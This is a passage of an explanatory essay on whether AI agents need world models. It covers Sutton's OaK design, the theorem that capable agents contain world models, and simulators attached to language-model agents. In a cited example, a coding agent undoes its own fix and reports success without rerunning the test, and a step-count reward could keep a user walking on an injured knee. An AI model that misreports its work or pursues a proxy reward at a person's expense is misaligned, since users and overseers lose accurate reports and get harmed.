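where γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The agent moves V(s) a small way towards the corrected estimate and, if δ is positive, becomes more likely to repeat the action. Suppose a chess program receives a reward of 1 for winning and nothing otherwise. If capturing a piece raises its predicted chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7, then δ is 0.2 with γ at 1, and the program learns from the capture long before the game ends. Sutton thinks the same mechanism could guide someone through the ten years it may take to build a successful company.

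The transition model learns from everything the agent senses, and Patel agrees that language models fall short here. A language model trained only on whether its final answer was right learns on the order of one bit per episode, though an episode may be tens of thousands of tokens long. Developers could also train it on every token it observes, but Patel has heard from researchers that the simplest way of doing this works poorly. The difference in how much the two models learn from an episode is a better argument for Sutton's design than the claim that language models have no goals, because it holds even when the reward is clear.

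Silver and Sutton apply the idea to agents for everyday use. A health assistant would follow someone's sleep and activity for months instead of answering isolated questions. Its reward would come from measured consequences, which they call a *grounded reward*. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report how it tasted, whereas an expert reading the recipe can only guess. For a request such as "improve my fitness", a neural network would combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into one number, and the user's feedback would adjust the network over time. But an agent rewarded for step counts might keep a user walking on an injured knee until the user complained. Silver and Sutton accept that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

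They don't propose to discard language models. An agent could use one to choose actions while planning, or to simulate their results.

### OaK

Sutton's design for such an agent is called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a condition for stopping, such as walking until you reach the door. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the abstract of a talk by Sutton, lists five steps by which the agent builds its own abstractions. At a lecture at MIT in May 2026, he illustrated the idea with a video of a baby playing with toys, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). For a baby with a rattle, the steps might be:

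1. Construct a feature of the state, such as "the rattle is making a sound".
2. Pose the subtask of bringing that feature about.
3. Learn an option that solves it, such as gripping the rattle and shaking it.
4. Learn a model of the option, which predicts where the whole behaviour leads.
5. Plan with that model, treating "sound the rattle" as a single move.

The agent builds further features from the ones it has and repeats the cycle at a higher level. Eventually, it could plan a flight to another city without considering individual muscle movements.

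Every part of OaK keeps learning, which ordinary neural networks do badly. Training on new data can overwrite what a network already knows (*catastrophic forgetting*), and long training can wear away its ability to learn anything new (*loss of plasticity*). In OaK, each weight wᵢ has its own step size αᵢ, so that an update to reduce the error L is

wᵢ ← wᵢ − αᵢ ∂L/∂wᵢ.

The agent also learns the step sizes. Weights that hold settled knowledge should end up with tiny step sizes, so that a new example barely changes them. Sutton would also use *continual backprop*, an algorithm that keeps adding units with fresh random weights during training, to preserve the network's ability to learn. He told the MIT audience that reliable continual learning does not exist yet, and that this is the main reason he has no large-scale examples of OaK.

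### The big world hypothesis

In July 2026, Sutton left the programmer John Carmack's company Keen to found Oak Lab, which aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts (Constantin 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). That August, he and his co-founder and former student, Khurram Javed, explained their plans in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia. Sutton mentioned that he had talked to the hosts that day about investing.

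Their main premise is the *big world hypothesis*, that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains other agents. Any agent must therefore rely on rough approximations, and it does best by continually adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. Suppose an assistant can store only one number, the length its user prefers for emails. If half of all users want 50 words and half want 150, a fixed setting of 100 is wrong by 50 words for everyone, while an assistant that adjusts to its user can get close to the right length. A bigger model can store more numbers, but *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting in which being part of the environment limits an agent whatever its capacity.

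A language model can handle the emails by keeping a note of what its user prefers. Javed accepts that context helps, but he argues that it works only because the network has already learned how to use such information. He wants agents that can relearn more deeply, as people can after losing the sense of where their limbs are. These people cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to do it by watching their feet. The big world hypothesis implies that agents must keep adapting. Whether they must adapt by changing their weights depends on how much of what they need to learn could be written in a note.

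The same premise leads Sutton to call training on synthetic data "a big mistake", since any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. Javed adds that human experts have to decide what to simulate. When Sequoia's Sonya Huang pointed out that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation, he replied that their engineers have to keep finding and fixing the differences from real roads. He objects to simulators that people build and maintain, and would instead have agents learn their own world models and correct them from experience. The objection is weaker for programming, because a test environment can run real Python instead of approximating it, though it still leaves out the people who will use the program.

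### Weights that never change

Sutton's sharpest complaint in 2026 is that a language model's weights never change once it is in use. The hosts offered the autocomplete model in the code editor Cursor as a counterexample, and Javed agreed that it learns continually. As he understands it, Cursor pools data from many users before each update, which reduces forgetting. He wants a model that can learn from one person's stream of data, so that what it learns doesn't have to be a compromise with 100,000 other people.

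The dispute is narrower than it was in 2025. Javed now says that developers can do as much pretraining as they like, provided the model keeps learning afterwards, and Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". They still wouldn't start from an existing model, because the network has to learn its step sizes along with its knowledge, but Javed thinks their methods could train a new foundation model. David Silver has moved further from current practice. His company's investors Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to use no pretraining.

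Patel agrees that language models lack continual learning and need it, but he suspects that developers could add it. One idea is to give a model a tool for fine-tuning itself and use reinforcement learning to teach it when to use the tool. He says he doesn't know how well this would work. Continual learning would also create a new problem for safety testing, because an agent whose weights change in use is no longer quite the agent its developers tested.

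### Where Sutton and LeCun disagree

Sutton and LeCun both want agents that plan with a learned world model, and both doubt that language models will be enough. They disagree about how the agent should learn. LeCun objects to the number of trials that reinforcement learning needs, and thinks a machine should learn most of what it knows by watching. Sutton wants the agent to learn mainly by acting, since much of the knowledge he has in mind is about what its actions lead to.

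LeCun and Sutton also disagree about goals. LeCun would hard-wire several intrinsic costs to keep the agent from behaving badly. Sutton wants to build in as little as possible and holds that every goal can be reduced to maximising a single reward number, according to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way*. Sutton's agent invents its own subtasks, whereas LeCun has a configurator set subgoals but doesn't specify how it works.

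Javed criticises world models that predict only the next second or millisecond. That criticism would apply to V-JEPA 2-AC, though LeCun also wants longer-range models. In the Sequoia interview, Sutton said that the field has no instances of learning a model and then planning with it. But V-JEPA 2-AC learns a model and plans with it, as does DeepMind's MuZero, which Sutton and Silver cite in their paper. Javed immediately narrowed Sutton's claim to models built on abstractions the agent discovered for itself.

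Sutton's argument applies in full to an agent that works only with text, unlike LeCun's argument about sensor data. A coding agent that has worked on a company's software every day for a year still begins its next task with the same weights it had on the first day, unless someone has retrained it.

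## The case that capable agents already contain a world model

LeCun and Sutton both think language models lack a world model, and want to give agents one. One reply is that an agent can often manage without a world model, because it can act and see what happens. Another is that a capable agent must already have one, since it could not have become capable otherwise. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) turned this second reply into a theorem in *General agents need world models*. How far the two replies conflict depends largely on whether the agent can experiment before it has to commit itself.

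### Using the world in place of a model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model. Earlier robots typically built a map from their sensor readings, planned a route on it and followed the route. They were slow, and the plan could fail if someone moved a chair in the meantime. Brooks instead built robots in layers that each linked sensing to movement. One robot had a layer for avoiding obstacles, another for wandering and a third for heading towards distant places. Brooks gave it no central model of the room, and it didn't need to predict where a chair would be because it could sense obstacles directly.

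A language-model agent writing software can likewise make a change and run the tests instead of predicting whether the change will fix the program. Suppose each attempt has an independent 30% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is then 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. An agent that gets one attempt, as when it emails a customer, has only a 30% chance of success.

Trying things out works best when the agent learns quickly what went wrong. Suppose a task involves five decisions with ten options each. If every wrong choice immediately produces an error message, the agent needs at most 50 attempts. If it learns only at the end whether all five choices were right, it may need 100,000. An agent that stops at the first passing result also needs tests that catch faults, or it will accept a wrong result.

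The agent must also be able to undo its failed attempts. Software is unusually well suited to this because version control restores earlier code, and an agent can run a risky command on a copy of the disk, which then serves as a kind of explicit simulator. By contrast, a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover.

Even in software, where an agent can run the tests instead of predicting the result of a particular change, it still has to know which changes are worth trying. The theorem concerns how much a policy must reflect about the world to choose well.

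### What Richens and colleagues proved

A later version of the paper, *General agents contain world models* (2025), presents the theorem partly as an answer to Brooks. The theorem assumes an environment with a finite set of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P = p(s′ | s, a), and these probabilities never change. The agent sees the current state in full and can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions.

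The simplest goal is to reach one of a set of states, either at the next step or eventually. A goal of *depth* n is a sequence of up to n such sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent need not be perfect. Its *failure rate* d measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with d = 0.1 achieves it at least 72% of the time, and one with d = 0.9 at least 8% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent keeps within its failure rate on every goal of depth up to n. Its choices alone then determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

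|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) ).

Estimates of this kind make up a world model in the narrow sense, because they predict what an action will lead to. The theorem applies to any agent that is competent enough, regardless of how it learned or what parts it has. Zhu's suggestion that one network can learn both a policy and a world model relied on training the network to predict observations, but the theorem does not require such training. It applies even if a competent enough agent learned entirely by imitating people, which Sutton thinks does not produce a world model.

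### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

The proof describes a procedure for extracting P by offering the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a robot arm has a 70% chance of picking up a cup each time it tries, and a researcher who does not know this wants to find out from the robot's choices. The researcher gives it a goal with two alternatives:

- press the left button, then try to pick up the cup ten times and succeed at most k times
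- press the right button, then try ten times and succeed more than k times.

The robot must press a button before it touches the cup, and it is not allowed to fumble on purpose. The researcher repeats the offer with k = 0, k = 1 and so on, and records which button the robot presses each time.

When k is 6, the chance of more than six successes is 65%, so the best possible agent presses the right-hand button. When k is 7, the chance of at most seven successes is 62%, so it presses the left-hand one. The switch at 7 out of 10 shows that P is about 0.7. In general, the best agent switches at the median number of successes, which is close to P times the number of tries.

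A worse agent may switch slightly too early or too late. With d = 0.5, it can choose the less likely alternative only if that alternative is at least half as likely as the other, which is the case when k is 6 or 7. When k is 5 or 8, one alternative is more than five times as likely as the other, so the agent has to choose the more likely one. The switch must therefore come at 6, 7 or 8, which puts the estimate between 0.6 and 0.8.

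Each try uses up two sub-goals, one for taking the action in the right state and one for the result, and the button adds another. A goal with 25 tries therefore has a depth of 51. For P = 0.5, the formula gives these maximum errors:

| Depth n | Tries | Failure rate d | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 25 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| 51 | 25 | 0.9 | 0.316 |
| 501 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.033 |
| 501 | 250 | 0.9 | 0.100 |

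An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 501 must therefore contain about as accurate a model as one that achieves nine tenths on goals of depth 51. This is plausible because, with P = 0.5, the chance of more than 150 successes in 250 tries is below one in a thousand. An agent that bet on this outcome would achieve far less than a tenth of the best possible success rate.

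The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If P is 5%, an agent with n = 51 and d = 0.1 may have an error of up to 4.6 percentage points, so the probability implied by its choices could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 9.6%. In the disk-space example, deletion was a bad choice at a 5% chance of losing the only copy, but it would have been the better choice at 0.4%. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard and still be too inaccurate for such a decision. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent may never have to learn some low-probability transitions.

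### Short-sighted agents and single goals

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent does not need a world model if it pursues only goals it can achieve with its next action. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not the probabilities themselves. For example, it would choose the same action whether the chances were 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%. The proof uses an extreme case in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, so the probabilities cannot be inferred from the agent's choices.

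Pursuing a single long-term goal doesn't require much of a world model either. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows how much an observer who knew nothing about the environment would learn from the optimal policy of an agent with one fixed reward function. With S states and A actions, the observer would learn S log₂ A bits, because the agent has to pick the right action in every state. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. A full description of the same environment consists of 1,900 separate probabilities, so the policy reveals very little of it.

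The theorem therefore depends mainly on the agent having a variety of goals. This strengthens the case that language models contain world models, since developers train them on a very wide range of tasks. A model trained to do one narrow job well would have much less need to learn how its environment works.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random action, with ten agents at each level of experience. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them, but the procedure still worked. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. They also measured the greatest depth n at which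 each agent kept its average failure rate to 4%, and found that the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

However, the agents were model-based, meaning that each one built an explicit world model from its experience and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a world model, using only an agent's choices, when the agent has one. It doesn't test whether a model-free agent acquires a world model in training. Researchers have mostly investigated that question by looking inside networks.

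Querying the agents about longer goals soon stopped reducing the error. For the most experienced agents, it fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.032 at depth 100, but only to 0.031 at depth 600. The remaining error was probably in the agents' own models, which more queries could not correct.

### Random choices and hidden states

Unlike the agents in the theorem, language-model agents choose partly at random, because the software usually samples each token from the model's probabilities, and they rarely see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to cover both conditions.

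For random policies, the failure rate has to be below 0.5, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two buttons would reach at least half the best possible success rate, and we would learn nothing from its choices. The bound is also looser. With P = 0.5, 25 tries and d = 0.1, the maximum error rises from 0.105 to about 0.19. Cifuentes finds this reasonable, since an agent that randomises can avoid learning exactly which option is better.

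The extension to hidden states is less reassuring than it sounds, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals have no deadline, so the agent can press a button and then act at random until it happens to have made all its tries. Only the first choice requires knowledge, and the agent may achieve the goal without finding out that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, the agent might not need to know the true probabilities. A penalty for taking too long could also make the result false. People who use agents usually care about the true state of their files, but they also care how long the work takes.

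Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. A goal such as "at most 12 successes in 25 tries" covers about 16.8 million orders of success and failure, and the original theorem treats each as a separate alternative. Cifuentes needs only two alternatives at a time, such as a run of successes or a run of failures. Suppose a perfect agent would rather bet on three failures in a row than on one success, but would rather bet on one success than on four failures in a row. If P is the chance of success on each try, then (1 − P)³ is at least P, and P is at least (1 − P)⁴, so P must be between about 0.276 and 0.318.

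The theorem also assumes a limit on failure for every goal, whereas people usually measure real agents by their average success. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a version that uses the average failure rate over a set of either-or goals and allows random policies. But its limit on the model's error never falls below the average failure rate, no matter how many tries the goals involve. An agent that falls 30% short of the best on average could therefore have estimates that are wrong by 0.3 on average. The surprising last row of the table, in which a very unreliable agent has a fairly accurate model, depends on the stronger assumption that failure is limited for every goal.

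Nayebi also shows that agents need memory when part of the environment's state is hidden from them. If two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, an agent that can't tell them apart will do badly on at least one of them. For example, `rm` prints nothing on success, so an agent has to keep track of what it deleted. But an agent only needs to make the distinctions its goals require. If its tasks only require it to judge whether a backup is more likely than not to exist, it can treat a 60% chance and a 95% chance alike.

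### Causes

Richens and Everitt proved a related result in 2024 about agents that cope with changes to their environment. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* explains in plain language that if an agent keeps doing well when someone intervenes on its environment in various ways, one can reconstruct a model of the environment's causal structure by querying the agent. The result holds for almost all environments that meet the theorem's assumptions. The error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to how far the agent's choices fall short of optimal.

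An agent needs more knowledge to cope with a new environment than to pursue new goals in the same one. Suppose a company's server often has a full disk and a crashed database at the same time. The full disk might crash the database, or the crashed database might fill the disk with error logs. Richens and colleagues show that the transition probabilities are generally compatible with either direction of causation, so an agent could achieve any goal on this server without knowing which problem causes the other. But if an administrator moved the logs to another machine, the agent would have to know this to predict what would happen next.

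A coding agent that works on many companies' systems constantly faces changes like this. If it handles them well, the 2024 theorem gives some reason to think it has learned about causes as well as sequences of events. But the theorem concerns systematic interventions, so success at a range of ordinary programming tasks is weaker evidence.

### Competence in pieces

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent is equally competent everywhere. They prove that imperfect agents whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state will exceed any given failure rate on some sufficiently deep goal. This is a problem for the claim that even a very unreliable agent must have an almost perfect model if its goals are deep enough, because these agents can't stay within a fixed failure rate as goals get deeper.

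The original theorem still holds despite the objection, because it assumes competence only up to a chosen depth. Richens and colleagues also note that their proof uses only a small set of goals for each transition, so the agent does not have to be good at everything. A language-model agent also falls outside the class that Lu and colleagues consider, because its choices depend on the history in its prompt.

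Lu and colleagues propose checking one transition at a time. Their procedure identifies transitions on which an agent performs well and bounds the error in the agent's implied probabilities for them. At a goal depth of 100, the bound is 0.67%, compared with 5.31% from the original theorem. However, the procedure needs a transition's true probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide whether the transition passes. Developers can therefore use it to audit an agent in a test environment they already understand, but not to learn how an unfamiliar system behaves.

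They also tried it in a maze with 625 positions. When they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, it often got stuck going in circles.

This is a plausible picture of language-model agents. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) likewise treats language models as partial world models rather than full ones. An agent that reliably uses version control in thousands of projects must have learned a good deal about what the common commands do, but it can succeed there without knowing what will happen when it restarts one company's old payroll system. Developers who want to rely on its predictions about that system would have to test it on tasks that depend on those predictions.

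### Committing before trying

The proof depends on the robot having to press a button before it tries to pick up the cup. If it could try 20 times before choosing, it could estimate P from the results without knowing anything about cups beforehand. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent that can't learn a model in advance must learn as it goes, at whatever speed the environment allows. Their theorem is about agents that choose well the first time, so Brooks's approach could still work where an agent can experiment easily, as in much of programming.

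The theorem does not cover irreversible actions, which are the ones agents most need to get right the first time. It assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is false once the agent has deleted the only copy of a file. The procedure also has the agent return to the same state and repeat the action many times, which is impossible if the action destroys something. A language-model agent's skill at reversible tasks therefore doesn't guarantee that it has learned what its irreversible actions will do. It may well have learned this from text, but showing that would take evidence other than the theorem.

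### Containing a model and using one

Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model. Richens and colleagues say that it doesn't show how the agent uses that information, or whether it plans. Suppose a driver has a book that lists the fastest route between every pair of towns for every combination of road closures. A patient reader could work out a lot about the relative speeds of the roads from the book, but the driver just looks up each route and never thinks about how fast any road is.

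One reply is that no agent could store such a book. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so a network of fixed size can't hold a separate answer for each. If it handles new goals well, it probably computes its answers from something more compact, and a world model is an obvious candidate. This seems plausible to me, but it is separate from the proof, which needs only a small fraction of those goals.

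Richens and colleagues take the theorem as a reason to build explicit world models. Model-free methods were attractive mainly because they avoided the difficulty of learning how the world works. If general agents have to learn this anyway, developers might as well work on it directly and get a model they can inspect and plan with. But the theorem equally supports continuing to train language models on more varied tasks and letting the world model develop inside them, because it doesn't show which design learns a world model more efficiently.

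The authors also hope that developers could extract a world model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans for safety. The experiment's environment has 2,000 possible transitions. Finding the switching point for each takes about 5 questions if the goals involve 25 tries, or roughly 10,000 questions in all. But a folder of 1,000 files, each either backed up or not, already has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, so extracting the whole model from a coding agent would take a very different method. Developers could still ask about a few transitions that matter.

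## The case for adding a world model to the language model

Developers who accept that a language model already holds useful predictions may still doubt that it holds enough of them or uses them when it acts. The middle position in this debate is to keep the model for its broad knowledge and its ability to take a goal stated in a sentence, and to add what it lacks. Supporters of this position disagree about what is missing and whether to add it outside the network or in its weights.

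### Two accounts of the gap

*Agentic Cognitive Depth*, from October 2026, uses "world model" for everything an agent keeps track of that can help it choose, check or revise an action. Its seven parts are:

- facts about the domain
- what each tool requires and does
- how the environment responds to actions
- the agent's own abilities and limits
- the users and other agents involved
- what the user wants, as opposed to what the user literally asked for
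- what causes what.

This is much broader than a world model in the narrow sense, because only the parts about tools, the environment and causes predict the effects of actions. According to the paper, the language model in current agents works out the task again at every call and has little information about its own limits beyond its confidence in a single step.

The paper also proposes that agents keep these parts up to date. At each step, an agent would read what is relevant, act, retract any belief that the result contradicts, and write the correction back. In the paper's example, a coding agent changes `<` to `<=` to fix a failing test, meets a different failure, and restores the original `<` while fixing the new one. It then reports success without running the test again. With an explicit record of the first edit, the agent, or a program that checks its plans, could compare the second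 edit with the first. But the agent's prompt may well have already contained the first edit, in which case the agent had a record and failed to use it. The paper reports no experiments, and it acknowledges that a purely neural agent could in principle do as well.

*Belief-State Engine*, from September 2026, is more specific. It argues that what an agent lacks is a sufficient summary of its history, namely the belief b over hidden states. The engine is a program outside the language model that updates the belief after each action a and observation o, and shows the model the belief instead of the history. It first predicts how the action has changed the state, and then corrects for what the agent observed:

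b̄(s′) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

b′(s′) = p(o | s′, a) b̄(s′) / Σ p(o | s″, a) b̄(s″).

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a folder holds the only copy of something, and the agent starts a backup job that copies such folders 80% of the time. The prediction step lowers the chance to 1%. The job then ends with a warning, which appears 90% of the time when there is still no other copy and 5% of the time when there is one. The correction step raises the chance to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%. The agent should now treat deleting the folder as riskier than it did before the backup.

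All of these percentages except the starting belief come from a world model. The engine does not learn this model, so developers have to supply it, which is easy for a textbook problem but hard for a company's servers.

The paper's clearest result is on one of those textbook problems, with a tiger behind one of two doors. Listening has a reward of −1 and indicates the safe door 85% of the time. Opening the safe door has a reward of 10, and opening the other has a reward of −100. After one report, opening the indicated door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two reports that agree, the probability that the indicated door is safe rises to 97% and the expected reward to about 6.7, so it is better to wait for the second report.

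With the engine, GPT-4o opened the safe door in 38 of 40 episodes. It did so in 32 both when it saw only the latest report and when it kept its own belief in ordinary words. In both those conditions, it always opened a door immediately. However, a second run of the engine with the same settings succeeded in only 21 of 25 episodes. On a larger task, attacking a simulated network with 64 possible states, the three versions' average rewards did not differ clearly.

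The paper's abstract mentions six baselines and a replication on an open-weights model, but the experiments covered only three agents, including the engine, and didn't include the replication. They also left out the ordinary agent that sees its whole history, the design the paper criticises. The tiger result suggests that explicit probabilities can make a model wait for more evidence, but it doesn't show that an agent with a full history needs them.

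### Propose, predict, score, act

The engine keeps track of the present. Most researchers who attach a world model want to look ahead with it, using a loop much like LeCun's planner but with language models in place of his modules. Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R-WoM*, set out the usual form. One of their tasks is to copy a screenshot from the desktop to the position of the cursor in a document, and the loop would handle it like this:

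1. *Propose.* The language model suggests several actions, such as opening the desktop folder to copy the file, or choosing "Insert Image" in the document.
2. *Predict.* For each suggestion, the world model describes the next state, a likely next action and the state after that, up to a fixed number of steps. Opening the folder loses the cursor's position, while "Insert Image" keeps it.
3. *Score.* A judge, often another call to a language model, rates or ranks the predicted outcomes against the goal.
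4. *Act.* The harness carries out the first action of the best-scoring sequence.
5. *Observe and correct.* The agent reads the actual screen, uses it in place of the predicted one, and starts again.

*Reasoning via Planning* (2023) was an early example of this approach. A language model predicted the results of actions while a search algorithm explored a tree of possible actions. WebDreamer (2024) applied the idea to websites. In both, a language model with a different prompt served as the world model. Prompting a model this way makes its predictions explicit but adds no knowledge. At best, it gets the model to use what it already knows before acting. To add knowledge, developers have to train the predictor on the environment or give it documents to consult.

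### How far ahead a simulation can go

If a world model predicts each step with 95% accuracy, and errors are independent and never corrected, an n-step simulation is entirely correct with probability 0.95ⁿ, or about 60% for 10 steps and 21% for 30. LeCun used the same formula in his argument about tokens, but it doesn't hold for agents that can repair their mistakes after an error message. A simulation provides no such messages, because each state is predicted only from the previous predicted state.

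Mei and colleagues tested short and long predictions separately. In the short test, a model saw a web page and an action, and had to pick which of two similar pages came next. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was right 77% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 81% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 86%. In the long test, the models wrote plans for whole tasks, and a judge compared the plans with the software's documentation. Only 50%, 55% and 65% of the plans matched, respectively.

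The researchers conclude that accuracy decays quickly over long procedures, but the scores on the short and long tests aren't comparable, because guessing would score 50% on the short test and almost nothing on the long one. When the models could read a relevant tutorial, 85–95% of their plans matched, so much of their difficulty came from missing information about particular programs rather than from errors building up.

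Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, measured the accumulation of errors more directly. They trained small language models to predict the next state in five text environments, using 40,000 to 160,000 recorded runs for each. They then ran seven agents entirely inside four of these simulators and replayed the agents' actions in the actual environments. The replay ratio below is the success rate of the replays divided by the agents' usual success rate in the actual environment. A ratio near 1 means that actions chosen in the simulator succeeded about as often as actions chosen there.

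| Environment | Exact next state, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples | Exact next state, trained Qwen2.5-7B | Replay ratio, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 57% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (tool calls) | 0% | 48.9% | not tested |

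In TextWorld, 70.6% accuracy per step would leave only 3% of ten-step simulations correct, but the replays did almost as well as ordinary runs. Different sentences can describe the same state, so many of the counted errors were only differences in wording. The formula therefore gives too low an estimate when it includes mistakes that don't affect what the agent should do.

WebShop is more like the environments people want agents for, but the simulator did worse there, mainly because it had to invent search results. Starting the simulation from actual search results raised the ratio for GPT-4o from 0.56 to nearly 1. The household and science simulators also had the advantage of a full description of the starting state, which an agent would normally lack and which can include the contents of closed drawers.

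A simulator also has to predict the effects of foolish actions, but a capable agent's runs contain few such actions. The first simulators learned only from GPT-4o's runs. When Li and colleagues took a smaller set of these runs and replaced some with runs by other agents, the replay ratio for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini in SciWorld rose from 0.49 to 0.81.

### Consulting a simulator before acting

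An agent that simulates only its next action avoids most of this accumulation. Li and colleagues tested this on purchases in WebShop, where buying ends the task and cannot be undone. The agent simulated each purchase and went ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to two such checks per task, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 25% to 31%. GPT-5 went from 51% to 53% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 61% to 62%, differences that could be chance. Allowing more checks did not reliably help. The simulator had also learned to predict whether a purchase would satisfy the request, so these gains come from prediction and scoring together.

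Here the harness controlled when simulations ran. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let the agent decide. They tested nine models that accept images, each with a simulator as an optional tool, on two grid puzzles, navigation through a 3D scene, and tasks for a robot arm. The simulator was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate.

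Access to the simulator lowered the average success rate of six models by 4 to 8 percentage points and left one unchanged. GPT-5 rose from 47% to 48% and GPT-5-mini from 41% to 43%. Models called the simulator in anywhere from 7% of tasks, for the smallest Qwen model, to almost 100%, for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5 called it in 21%. The models used it less for questions about images, where the simulator was a video generator. Five of the nine called it for fewer than 1% of those questions, and GPT-5 never did.

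Qian and colleagues estimate that agents misused about 15% of the predictions. Some agents misread them, some kept replanning without making progress, and some got stuck repeating the same actions. Success was also lower when agents called the simulator more often, although they may have called it more on tasks they were already failing. When the researchers required a simulation before every action, average success fell on all four kinds of task.

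Since the predictions were accurate, a better world model would not have helped. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, though. In the procedure the paper describes, simulated steps count towards the same limit as real ones, so an agent that simulates has fewer actions left for the task. GPT-5 still improved from 77% to 89% on one puzzle, which involves crossing a frozen lake without falling in.

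Mei and colleagues got better results by building simulation into the harness. Their system, R-WoM, looks up tutorials for the software in use and gives them to the world model, which predicts and ranks the outcomes of the candidate actions. The table shows success rates on tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark for using desktop programs, and the number of tokens each method fed to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Method | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Input tokens, Sonnet 4.5 |
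|---|---|---|---|---|
| No additions | 29.4% | 48.2% | 59.1% | 29 million |
| Tutorials only | 27.8% | 50.8% | 60.4% | 31 million |
| Simulation only (WebDreamer) | 31.2% | 49.7% | 62.1% | 205 million |
| Simulation with tutorials (R-WoM) | 39.1% | 56.7% | 67.8% | 69 million |
| R-WoM, simulating only when unsure | 37.8% | 55.2% | 66.4% | 32 million |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, tutorials alone added 1.3 points and simulation alone added 3.0, but the two together added 8.7. The tutorials apparently help most when the model uses them to predict what a particular click will do. They also let it look further ahead. R-WoM improved up to about three simulated steps, while WebDreamer stopped improving after two.

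These tasks favour the method because the researchers chose ones that have tutorials. For tasks without tutorials, they wrote substitutes from recordings of other agents' work, and R-WoM added about 3.5 points for each of the three models.

### Practising in a simulator

A simulator can also generate training data for an agent that then works without the simulator. Li and colleagues trained one agent on 1,000 successful runs from the real environment and another on 1,000 from their simulator. In SciWorld, the two agents did equally well, and an agent trained on both sets did better than either. In WebShop, training on simulated runs worked nearly as well as training on real ones.

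Javed's objection to simulators that people build and maintain applies less here, because this one learned from recorded experience. But the SciWorld simulator learned from 40,000 actual runs, so saving 1,000 runs doesn't by itself justify training it. The method is worthwhile if developers reuse the simulator for many agents, or if actual runs are slow, expensive or dangerous and recordings already exist. The recordings also limit what an agent can learn from the simulator, since its predictions about events that never occurred in them are only guesses.

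### Training the agent to predict

In 2026, several groups trained the agent itself to predict what would follow its actions, instead of using a separate simulator. An agent's runs already record what followed each action, but reinforcement learning normally uses these observations only as context and updates the weights based on whether the task succeeded.

Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, point out how much this wastes. In their setting, often fewer than 15% of an 8-billion-parameter model's attempts solved the task, and the failures taught it little, even though they were full of file listings and error messages. ECHO adds a second term to the quantity that training reduces:

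L = L_RL + λ L_env, with L_env = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

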